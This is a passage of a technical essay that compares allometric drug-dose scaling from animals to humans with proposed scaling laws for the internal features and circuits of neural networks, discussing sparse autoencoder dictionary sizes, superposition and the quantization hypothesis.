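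Human enzyme activity can come from liver cells in a dish. Suppose that a million human liver cells clear an invented drug at 5 microlitres per minute. With about 120 million cells per gram and a liver of 1,500 g, the whole organ has an intrinsic clearance of 900 mL per minute. If a tenth of the drug is unbound and liver blood flow is 1,470 mL per minute, the liver equation gives

clearance = 1,470 × 90 / (1,470 + 90) ≈ 85 mL per minute

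This calculation doesn't use animal clearance. It can also account for most of the pharmacokinetic failures above if one uses human binding values, adds a transporter, replaces a constant clearance with Vmax and Km, or enters an infant's enzyme levels. But it assumes that liver cells behave in a dish as they do in the body.

A more detailed model does not correct a bad estimate of clearance. In *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Predict Human Pharmacokinetics*, the same model of mithramycin gave very different results depending on the clearance estimate. Compared with patients' data, predicted exposure was 10.9 times too high with the three-species line and 6.3 times too high with scaling from the monkey. A third estimate, labelled "additional clearance", brought predicted exposure within 5% of the patients' data, but the predicted concentrations were typically about half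 the measured ones. The model therefore matched total exposure but not the shape of the concentration curve.

These models also need far more data than simple allometry. Besides the anatomy, a PBPK model may need the drug's unbound fraction, its distribution between blood cells and plasma, enzyme and transporter activity, and a K for every tissue. When there are few measurements, many combinations of these values fit equally well, so a model that fits well may still predict badly. Mallillin and colleagues add that measurements of transporter abundance vary considerably between donors and tissues. Machine learning can fill some gaps, but Baran and Gaburro (2026), in *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers*, warn that it risks overfitting when the mechanistic model already fits well and samples are small, as they often are in early drug development.

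### Setting the first dose from human cells

Even a PBPK model that predicted concentrations correctly would not have prevented the TGN1412 disaster. After the disaster, European regulators told developers of high-risk biological drugs to base the first dose on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). This is the human-cell method from the previous section, in which researchers often take the concentration that produces 10% of the maximum response in the cells and calculate the dose that would produce that concentration in a person.

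For an antibody that initially stays in the 3 litres of plasma, a threshold of 0.1 mg per litre corresponds to a dose of 0.3 mg. The monkey study in the previous section's example led to a starting dose of 34 mg, more than 100 times as much. Starting at 0.3 mg makes the trial longer, because it needs more steps to reach a useful dose. The method also works only if the cells in the dish show the response that matters. A short test of a drug's intended effect could easily miss slow damage to mitochondria like that caused by fialuridine.

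### When a body-weight fit is still useful

Allometry still gives a quick first estimate, and it works best when the body removes a drug by a process that mammals share. Gentamicin, which the kidneys filter out, is a good candidate, and so are many antibodies at concentrations that saturate their target. *To scale or not to scale* (Sharma and McNeill, 2009) lists drugs for which simple scaling is unlikely to work: those that bind heavily to proteins, undergo extensive metabolism and active transport, leave largely through bile or active secretion by the kidneys, or act on targets that differ between species. These categories cover a large share of modern drugs. The properties raise the risk that scaling will fail but don't guarantee it, since theophylline depends mainly on metabolism and still scales well to humans.

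Developers can check for some of these problems before they have animal data. The Extended Clearance Classification System uses a molecule's weight, electric charge and ability to cross membranes to predict whether enzymes, filtration or transporters will do most of the clearing. Mallillin and colleagues suggest starting with the body-weight fit and moving to more detailed models only as far as the drug's mechanism and the risk to volunteers require. The fit and a check on protein binding may be enough for a drug that the kidneys filter in every species, but an antibody against a new immune target needs tests in human cells from the start.

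## What an allometric law for neural networks would have to relate

Interpretability researchers do not appear to use the analogy between drug scaling and neural networks. They present their results as extensions of neural scaling laws. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counts neurons that recur across independently trained models and describes this as "extending scaling laws beyond macroscopic observables such as loss". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits similar curves to measures of how interpretable a model is.

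An allometric law for networks would have the form Y = aN^b, where Y is something inside the network, such as the number of features, and N is the network's size. Anyone who uses such a law to predict a large model from small ones relies on four premises:

1. A single scale can measure the size of a network.
2. The internal quantity means the same thing at every size.
3. The quantity changes smoothly with size.
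4. The relation continues beyond the sizes measured.

Drug scaling depends on the same four premises, with body weight in place of network size, and the cases where it fails suggest where a scaling law for networks might fail too.

### One scale for size

Even pharmacologists disagree about how to measure size. *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (Kudgus Lokken, Illamola and colleagues, 2026) compares total weight, body surface area and fat-free mass. In obese adolescents, clearance of the anaesthetic propofol tracks fat-free mass more closely than total weight, so dosing by total weight can lead to overdosing.

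Four measures of size are common for networks: the number of parameters, the number of neurons, the width (the length of the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token) and the training compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. If a transformer's depth grows in proportion to its width, its neurons grow as the square of the width and its parameters as the cube. The choice of measure then changes the exponent. Suppose that the parameters increase 1,000-fold and some internal quantity increases 100-fold:

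| Measure of size | Increases by a factor of | Exponent of the internal quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 10 | 2 |
| Neurons | 100 | 1 |
| Parameters | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Compute, with tokens in proportion to parameters | 1,000,000 | 0.33 |

The quantity grows sublinearly with parameters, in proportion to neurons, and faster than width. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of size was used. Dravid and colleagues measure size in neurons, and their language models cover a roughly 300-fold range in parameters but only a 50-fold range in neurons.

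Converting between measures is easy when each is a power law of the others, but this relationship does not hold in small models. The best-known case is how the optimal model size grows with compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that it grows as compute to the power 0.73, while the Chinchilla study (2022) found a power of 0.50. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model would be 29 times larger by the first result and 10 times larger by the second.

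Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to counting. The Kaplan study left out the embedding parameters, which mainly store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and it included very small models. If n is the number of other parameters, Pearce and Song's fit to the Chinchilla models gives

total parameters = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3)

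Embeddings make up more than four fifths of the total parameter count when n is 1 million but less than 5% when n is 1 billion. Over that range, n grows 1,000-fold and the total only about 180-fold. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla results with the Kaplan study's counting method and model sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

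They recommend counting everything, whereas pharmacologists who dose obese patients often prefer to exclude fat when measuring body size. These choices are compatible because the best measure of size depends on what one wants to predict.

A deeper objection is that no single measure may be enough. The Kaplan study found that a network's loss depends much more on its overall scale than on the details of its design. But *Architecture, Not Scale* compared circuits in six models and found that the type of attention mechanism determined the circuits' shape more reliably than the parameter count did. If that holds generally, someone who fits a line through models of different designs could mistake a difference in design for an effect of size.

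### Training data as a second variable

Two networks of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) lists 9 trillion training tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 2 trillion for Gemma-3-1B, although both have about a billion parameters. Beren, who writes a blog on machine learning, compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and its training data to the exposure time, since increasing either can bring out finer detail. The kind of data matters too, because a small model trained on a dataset rich in mathematics may learn mathematical features that a larger model trained on general web text would miss.

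Age plays a similar role in children, whose organs mature as they grow. Germovsek, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling clearance in paediatric pharmacokinetics*, collected published clearances for patients from newborns to adults and fitted them with and without a maturation function:

| Drug | Exponent from weight alone | Exponent with age included |
|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin (cleared by the kidneys) | 1.28 | 0.72 |
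| Midazolam (cleared by the liver) | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The first gentamicin exponent, fitted to weight alone, implies that a 70 kg adult clears 46 times as much of the drug as a 3.5 kg newborn. When the fit also includes age, size accounts for only a ninefold difference, and the newborn's immaturity accounts for a further factor of nearly three. The first exponent therefore included an effect of age as if it were an effect of size.

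The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Suppose that an internal quantity depends on parameters N and training tokens D as

Y = a × N^0.3 × D^0.4

In a hypothetical example, a quantity Y is proportional to N^0.3 × D^0.4, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If every model in the sample has 20 training tokens per parameter, D is proportional to N, so fitting Y against N alone gives an exponent of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the fit looks perfect. But if a model has 100 times the parameters and is trained on the same amount of data, the fit predicts a 25-fold increase in Y when the true increase is fourfold.

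Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied how to separate the effects of parameters and training tokens on the loss. They trained about 1,900 small models. Designs that did not tie tokens to parameters in fixed ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 varied the ratio too little to separate the two effects well, though most of those fits were still usable.

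Holding the data constant avoids this confusion but creates another. Every model in the Pythia family trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Comparing these two models is a little like comparing a two-year-old mouse with a two-year-old human. A study can avoid both problems by varying size and data separately, and a later section describes such measurements.

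### The same quantity in different models

Clearance has the same definition in a mouse and a human, even if different enzymes metabolize the drug. But it is not obvious what makes two circuits the same. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if head 2 in layer 4 does some job in one model, that gives no reason to expect head 2 in layer 4 to do it in another.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

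- **Functional:** they do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they connect to other parts in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The others add confidence and show where two models differ.

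Trott tested two of the five, timing and position, on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads are simple and useful for predicting text, so even small models should have them. A head divides its attention among the tokens available to it, and Trott scored each head by the average share that went to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine versions per size. The versions differed in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. He measured all 36 models at 16 points in training, on sentences from ten short stories.

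Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve, fitted to the highest-scoring head in each model, accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes, seeds and points in training. The correlation between two models' histories averaged 0.99 for the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. The heads' position was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

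Size had a small but systematic effect. In larger models, attention to the previous token began earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The higher peak may partly reflect the number of heads, because Trott recorded the best head in each model and larger models have many more heads. The best of a large group tends to score higher than the best of a small one, even if the typical head is no different. The measure also captures only which tokens heads attend to. Trott stresses in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that showing how heads affect the model's predictions would require intervening on them.

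These results favour basing an allometric law on quantities that measure timing or strength rather than on anything tied to a particular layer. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* likewise argues that requiring an exact match of components is too strict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, with an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying it.

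However, a single model may use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on variants of the same task, such as the problem of Mary and John with a third person added. In 86 of the 136 pairs of variants it tested, the circuit for one variant also worked on the other, but not the reverse. So indirect object identification may not have a single circuit whose size one can measure. If small and large models divide the variants among mechanisms differently, a trend in circuit size could partly reflect the choice of test sentences.

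### Quantities that depend on the measuring tool

Researchers can measure some quantities directly from a network. Anyone with the weights can count the neurons, and anyone who also has the same test sentences can reproduce Trott's previous-token scores. Other quantities depend on a tool and its settings. Researchers choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder in advance, and the size of a circuit changes with the faithfulness threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one widely used method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

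A quantity that depends on a tool can still follow a useful law. If a method finds half of the true features at every size, the measured line is too low but has the right slope. The trouble starts when the tool's error changes with size. Suppose that the true number of features grows with an exponent of 0.7, and that the method finds 80% of them in a small model but only 20% in one 100 times larger. The measured exponent is then

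0.7 + log(0.2 / 0.8) / log(100) ≈ 0.4

The points could still lie on a straight line, so a good fit would not reveal the problem. Drug scaling has a similar weakness because laboratories measure a drug's unbound fraction least accurately when the drug binds most tightly.

Dravid and colleagues' count of shared neurons lies somewhere in between. The count depends on which models they compare and how they define a match between neurons, and they note that such choices affect the coefficient more than the exponent. They also applied their method to untrained networks and found no systematic trend with size. This control shows that the method does not produce the trend by itself.

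### Smooth change with size

In drug scaling, the line can bend when a different process becomes the limiting one. Mallillin and colleagues mention clearance shifting from being limited by blood flow to being limited by enzyme capacity. A network's loss changes smoothly with size, but it is an average over a huge number of predictions, and averaging can hide sudden changes in single mechanisms.

Some of the parts change suddenly. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the number of features a network stored jumped from two to four and then to five as the features became sparser. Previous-token attention also appears over a fairly short stretch of training. The forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses hope for simple universal laws like those in physics, but a commenter on the post points out that abrupt phase transitions are central to physics too. A design change can also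 cause a step in the line, for instance if the larger models in a family use a different attention mechanism.

Large counts are more promising candidates for an allometric law than single mechanisms. If thousands of features each appear suddenly, but at different model sizes, their total can still rise smoothly. The number of heads in a two-head circuit can only change in whole steps. With an exponent of 0.1, a model ten times larger should have about 2.5 heads in that circuit, but a real model must have two or three.

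### Beyond the measured sizes

As with animals, a neural scaling law can have a high R² and still be unreliable far outside the data. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the standard Chinchilla formula for loss to a large set of training runs. R² was 0.995, but the error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The paper's own formula reduced the error to 0.41 inside the range but only to 2.32 far outside it. Choosing between formulas by how well they fit the small models would therefore have done little to improve predictions for the largest ones.

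These are results for the loss, which researchers have studied far more than any internal quantity. There is less reason to trust a long extrapolation for features and circuits. A theory that derives the exponent would help, as it does for metabolic rate. Dravid and colleagues offer one for shared neurons, based on how features compete for limited space.

### Where networks and animals differ

Network researchers have some advantages over pharmacologists, who have to use the species that exist, which differ in much more than size. Network researchers can train a model of almost any size they can afford, repeat the training with a new seed, record every activation and disable any component without harming anyone. Kricheli and colleagues used 1,900 models, while a pharmacologist may have only three or four species to compare.

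Prediction is also harder for networks because they lack the shared physiology of mammals, which inherited their livers, kidneys and many of their enzymes from common ancestors. Similarities between networks come from their design, their training data and the task of predicting text. These may still be enough to produce similar parts. In Trott's experiment, timing was more similar between pairs of larger models than between pairs of smaller ones, but this result covers only one simple kind of head in models of at most 410 million parameters.

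Developers often change the training recipe with size, so models in the same family can differ in more than size. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes making smaller Apertus models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's internal structure may then partly reflect the larger model's. Outsiders often can't tell what changed. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) notes that the developers of Llama and Qwen give only approximate token counts, and that it is unclear whether their smaller models trained on the full datasets. Most available models were also made for particular commercial or research purposes, so they are not a representative sample of the networks that one could train.

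### Conditions for a convincing test

Network researchers can leave out one model size at a time when fitting a law. *Population Pharmacokinetics and Extrapolation of NP-011 from Animal to Humans*, a study of a candidate drug for liver disease, does this with the mouse, the rat and the monkey. Unlike most pharmacologists, network researchers can also add more data points. With four sizes, the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 to get a 95% prediction interval. With the eight sizes in Pythia, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the multiplier falls to about 2.4.

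The figures in this table are reasonable minimums, not established standards:

| Choice | Condition |
|---|---|
| What to measure | A large count or an average with the same definition at every size. If it depends on a tool, check separately whether the tool's error changes with size. |
| How many sizes | At least eight, over a 100-fold range or more, with one design and one training recipe. Use several seeds per size, and vary the training tokens independently of the parameters. |
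| What control | The same measurement on untrained networks of every size. |
| What held-out test | A model at least ten times larger than any in the fit, with the prediction and its interval written down before anyone measures it. |

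## How the number of features changes with model size

The number of features is a large count, which makes it a good candidate for an allometric law, but it is hard to measure. Three different numbers are easy to confuse:

- The feature count is the number of features that the model itself represents. Researchers have no direct way to measure it in a language model.
- The dictionary size is the number of latents that researchers give a sparse autoencoder trained on the model.
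- The latents needed are the smallest number of latents that can reconstruct the model's activations to within a chosen error.

Of these, researchers can measure only the latents needed. Like a drug's volume of distribution, that number can be useful without matching anything physical.

### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied GPT-2 small and a series of increasingly large models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself. Their autoencoders keep the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses exactly how many are active. The team divided the squared reconstruction error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess.

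For GPT-4 and a dictionary of n latents, the fitted error was

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k held constant, this is just a power law in n plus a constant. For k = 32 it becomes

L = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.199

Other values of k give different exponents and constants:

| Active latents (k) | Exponent of n | Constant | Error with 1 million latents | Error with 16 million latents |
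|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 32 | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 128 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The error falls slowly as the number of latents grows. At k = 32, halving the part of the error that depends on n takes about 70 times as many latents. At k = 128, it takes about 23 times as many, so a larger dictionary helps more when more latents can be active at once. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

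*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar exponents for different data. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize whole texts, from astrophysics and machine learning. The error fell with exponents that increased with k, from 0.12 to 0.18. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 to 0.19 for k between 16 and 64. This agreement gives some support to the idea of a regular law, but it also suggests that the exponent may depend more on how autoencoders work than on anything specific to GPT-4.

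The constant has a large effect on the number of latents needed. At k = 32, an error of 0.30 takes about 16 million latents, 0.25 takes about a billion, and 0.21 takes more than 10 trillion. No dictionary gets below 0.199, whatever its size. Gao and colleagues included the constant because it made the fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress.

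These numbers come from one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines how the law varies from layer to layer. The numbers also apply only to dictionaries trained until they stop improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for this grew roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary 16 times larger needed about six times as many tokens. Researchers who train large dictionaries on too little data will see the error level off too early. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) therefore models dictionary size together with the diversity of the training activations.

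### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also held k at 32 and varied the size of the model. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was "worse", meaning that each increase in dictionary size reduced the error by less. This is the closest match to an allometric comparison because it applies the same tool, with the same setting, to models of the same design.

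The change in exponent makes it hard to summarize the result as a single law. Suppose that the error, ignoring the constant, is 1.5 × n^−0.16 in a small model and 1.5 × n^−0.12 in one with 100 times as many parameters. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| Target error | Latents needed, small model | Latents needed, large model | Exponent against parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
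| 0.30 | 23,000 | 670,000 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 million | 215 million | 1.04 |

The number of latents needed grows more slowly than model size at one error target and slightly faster than model size at the other. A single exponent can describe this growth at every target only if the error curves of small and large models are parallel on logarithmic axes. Phenytoin poses the same problem in pharmacology because its clearance depends on the dose.

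### Why a latent count is not a feature count

Besides their dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained two smaller ones on the same layer. The share of dead latents, which never activated on the test sample, rose with dictionary size:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
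| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only 11 times as many live latents. The number of live latents depends heavily on the training method, so this gap doesn't show that Claude was running out of features. Gao and colleagues used a different starting point for training and an extra loss term that makes dead latents active again, and only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead. Anthropic did not disclose how many parameters Claude 3 Sonnet has, so even a perfect feature count could not be plotted against model size.

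Live latents do not correspond one to one with features either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would be a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. If it were, its length would be the number of features.

One reason for doubt was feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. In an earlier study, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would contain the same information in finer pieces.

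To test whether larger dictionaries capture new information, Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes trained on GPT-2 small. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one reduces the error, the latent carries new information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and now represents it twice. A latent's direction predicted the result fairly well, so they used direction to classify all the latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one, including one that activated on the phrase "make sure". The other 879 resembled latents already in the smaller dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore miss features, and doubling the size adds both new latents and variants of old ones.

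Large dictionaries can also overcount features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time, and autoencoder training rewards having fewer active latents. The larger dictionary then has a latent for "blue square", although the network has only six features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 latents for 20 features.

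To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and described each latent with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so it is unclear how many latents are combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, since no single size gives the correct list of features.

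### Features with more than one dimension

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. In GPT-2, for instance, the representations of the days of the week form a circle. Researchers call such a curved shape a feature manifold. An autoencoder can cover a circle with four latents, or with 24 latents that each cover a short arc. The extra latents reduce the reconstruction error slightly but do not correspond to new features.

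Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how many latents such shapes could absorb. Their model makes three assumptions:

1. Some features are much more common than others. The frequency p of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α).
2. A feature covered by n latents contributes an error of n^−β whenever it occurs. A small β means that extra latents keep helping a little for a long time.
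3. Training divides the N available latents among the features so that the total error is as low as possible.

At the best division, moving one latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the total error. One more latent on feature i reduces it by an amount proportional to p × n^−(1+β), so this quantity must be equal for every feature that has latents. It follows that the i-th feature gets a number of latents proportional to

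i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, this falls off slowly with i. Most latents go to rarer features, and the number of features covered grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it falls off so fast that the most common features keep a constant share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features covered then grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.70, so 100 times as many latents cover only 25 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold that could absorb extra latents, and every other feature needed just one, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

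Whether real autoencoders behave like this depends on α and β, and neither is well known. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from how often latents activate in dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. On logarithmic axes, activation frequency fell with rank at a slope between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative. They also considered using the scaling exponents for language models' loss, 0.07 or 0.34, but called this highly speculative.

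Autoencoders trained on artificial shapes gave a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. Combined with an α of 0.34, this gives an exponent of 0.78 for the number of features covered. With an α of 0.07, the exponent is 0.98 and the problem almost disappears.

Some evidence also suggests that real manifolds don't absorb many latents. Features vary in strength, so the points spread out from the centre instead of lying on a thin shell. When the artificial shapes had this property, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. If many latents were covering one small shape, they would point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries did. Michaud and colleagues still leave the question open.

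### The error that remains

As dictionaries for GPT-2 small grew, each doubling reduced the error by less. According to Leask and colleagues, doubling the dictionary from 768 latents cut the error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 cut it by only 6%. All the dictionaries were trained on the same 300 million tokens, so the largest may have had too little data. If the remaining error consisted only of missing features, researchers could in principle keep enlarging the dictionary until the error vanished and then count the latents.

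Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is probably not caused by missing features. They fit a linear function to predict the autoencoder's error on each token from the model's activation. They called the part it predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A missing feature is a direction in the activation, so a linear function should be able to predict at least some of the error it causes. Across the dictionaries tested, for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error.

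In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger dictionaries with about the same number of active latents had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues concluded that missing features are mostly in the linear error, which shrinks as dictionaries cover more features.

They then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. A slower but better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is not the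 main cause of the nonlinear error.

The number of latents needed could rise with model size even if the number of features did not. If larger models had more nonlinear error, a dictionary would need more latents to reach the same total error, because it would have to reconstruct everything else more accurately. Ruling this out would require measuring the nonlinear error separately at every model size.

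### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Since dictionaries do not give the feature count, some researchers have tried to explain the loss curve with a theory of what models learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. Their quantization hypothesis has three parts:

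1. A network has either learned a given quantum or not.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks get further down the same list.
3. The k-th quantum helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(1+α).

A network that has learned the first n quanta makes avoidable errors only on text that needs the others. The shares of all the later quanta sum to a total proportional to n^−α, so the avoidable loss is too. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α.

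The theory therefore predicts that the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is an exponent of 1. With α = 0.083, it predicts that a model with 1,000 times the parameters has 1,000 times as many skills but only 44% less avoidable loss, because most of the added skills are rarely useful.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. For real language, they used the Pythia models. Loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, across the six smallest models. They left out the seventh and largest, which did not fit the trend.

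If the theory is right, the frequencies of Pythia's skills, plotted against rank, should have a slope of −1.083. To test this, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, assuming that tokens in one group rely on the same skill. The group sizes gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the prediction, but the test is weak, because a slope of −1.24 would mean that α is 0.24, almost three times the measured value.

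The exponent of 1 also depends on every skill needing the same number of parameters. If the k-th skill instead needed parameters in proportion to the square root of k, the number of skills would grow only as N^0.67. The loss would still follow a power law, so the loss curve alone could not be used to tell which assumption was right.

The hypothesis has other weaknesses. The loss on most tokens improves gradually as models get larger. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to most tokens depending on several skills, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one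 for training steps. A skill is also not the same as a feature, since one skill may use several features.

Data can also limit the number of features. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from D examples grows as D^(1/(1+α)), however many parameters it has. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, analyse a simple model in which rare features cause much of the loss because they never appear in the training data. In a family like Pythia, whose models all trained on the same data, the number of features might therefore level off in the largest models.

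### Two assumptions that conflict

*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that two common assumptions cannot both be true. One is that superposition within layers fully explains how networks represent features. The other is that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn the same features.

The argument is based on comparing two transformers with equal parameter counts, one twice as wide as the other. Parameter count is roughly proportional to width squared times the number of layers, so the wider model has a quarter of the layers. It therefore has half as many neurons, which Katta counts as width times layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that changes of shape like this hardly affect the loss. If both models have learned the same features, the wider one must represent twice as many features per neuron.

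Superposition can fit only a limited number of features into each neuron, and the limit depends on how rare the features are. Up to a constant factor, it is about 22 features if each is present once in 100 tokens and about 145 if each is present once in 1,000. How often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models, so the wider model cannot fit more features into each neuron by making them rarer.

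The conflict arises only if the narrower model is already close to its limit. If it is using a tenth of its capacity, the wider one can double the number of features per neuron. The argument also divides the features evenly among layers, although a feature can stay in the residual stream through many layers. Still, Katta identifies a problem for any scaling law. If performance depends on parameters but room for features depends on neurons, models of different shapes will not lie on one line. One possible solution in the note is that the room in each layer grows as the square of the width. The total room would then be proportional to the parameter count, as in the quantization hypothesis.

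### Superposition and the loss

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose an explanation of scaling that doesn't require the number of features to grow. They adapted the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 artificial features and a much smaller width m, and varied a training setting to control the amount of superposition.

With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss comes from the ignored features, so how it falls with width depends on how common those features are. This account is close to the quantization hypothesis.

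With strong superposition, the network represents every feature at every width, and the loss comes from interference. In a network of width m, a direction of length 1 has m components whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared component is 1/m. When the network spreads many features evenly over the space, the squared overlap between two of them is also about 1/m, and so is the loss they cause. A network ten times as wide therefore has about a tenth of the interference. This scaling holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, although the loss falls faster if a few features are much more common than the others.

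Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they allowed for a part of the loss that does not depend on size, the rest fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The average squared overlap between the directions for different tokens also fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

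This test used tokens as a stand-in for features. Because a vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens, the test shows how well models of different widths distinguish those tokens, not how many abstract features they represent. The toy networks also have no transformer layers, which presumably contribute to the loss in real models. Liu and colleagues suspect that depth matters more in models above 70 billion parameters.

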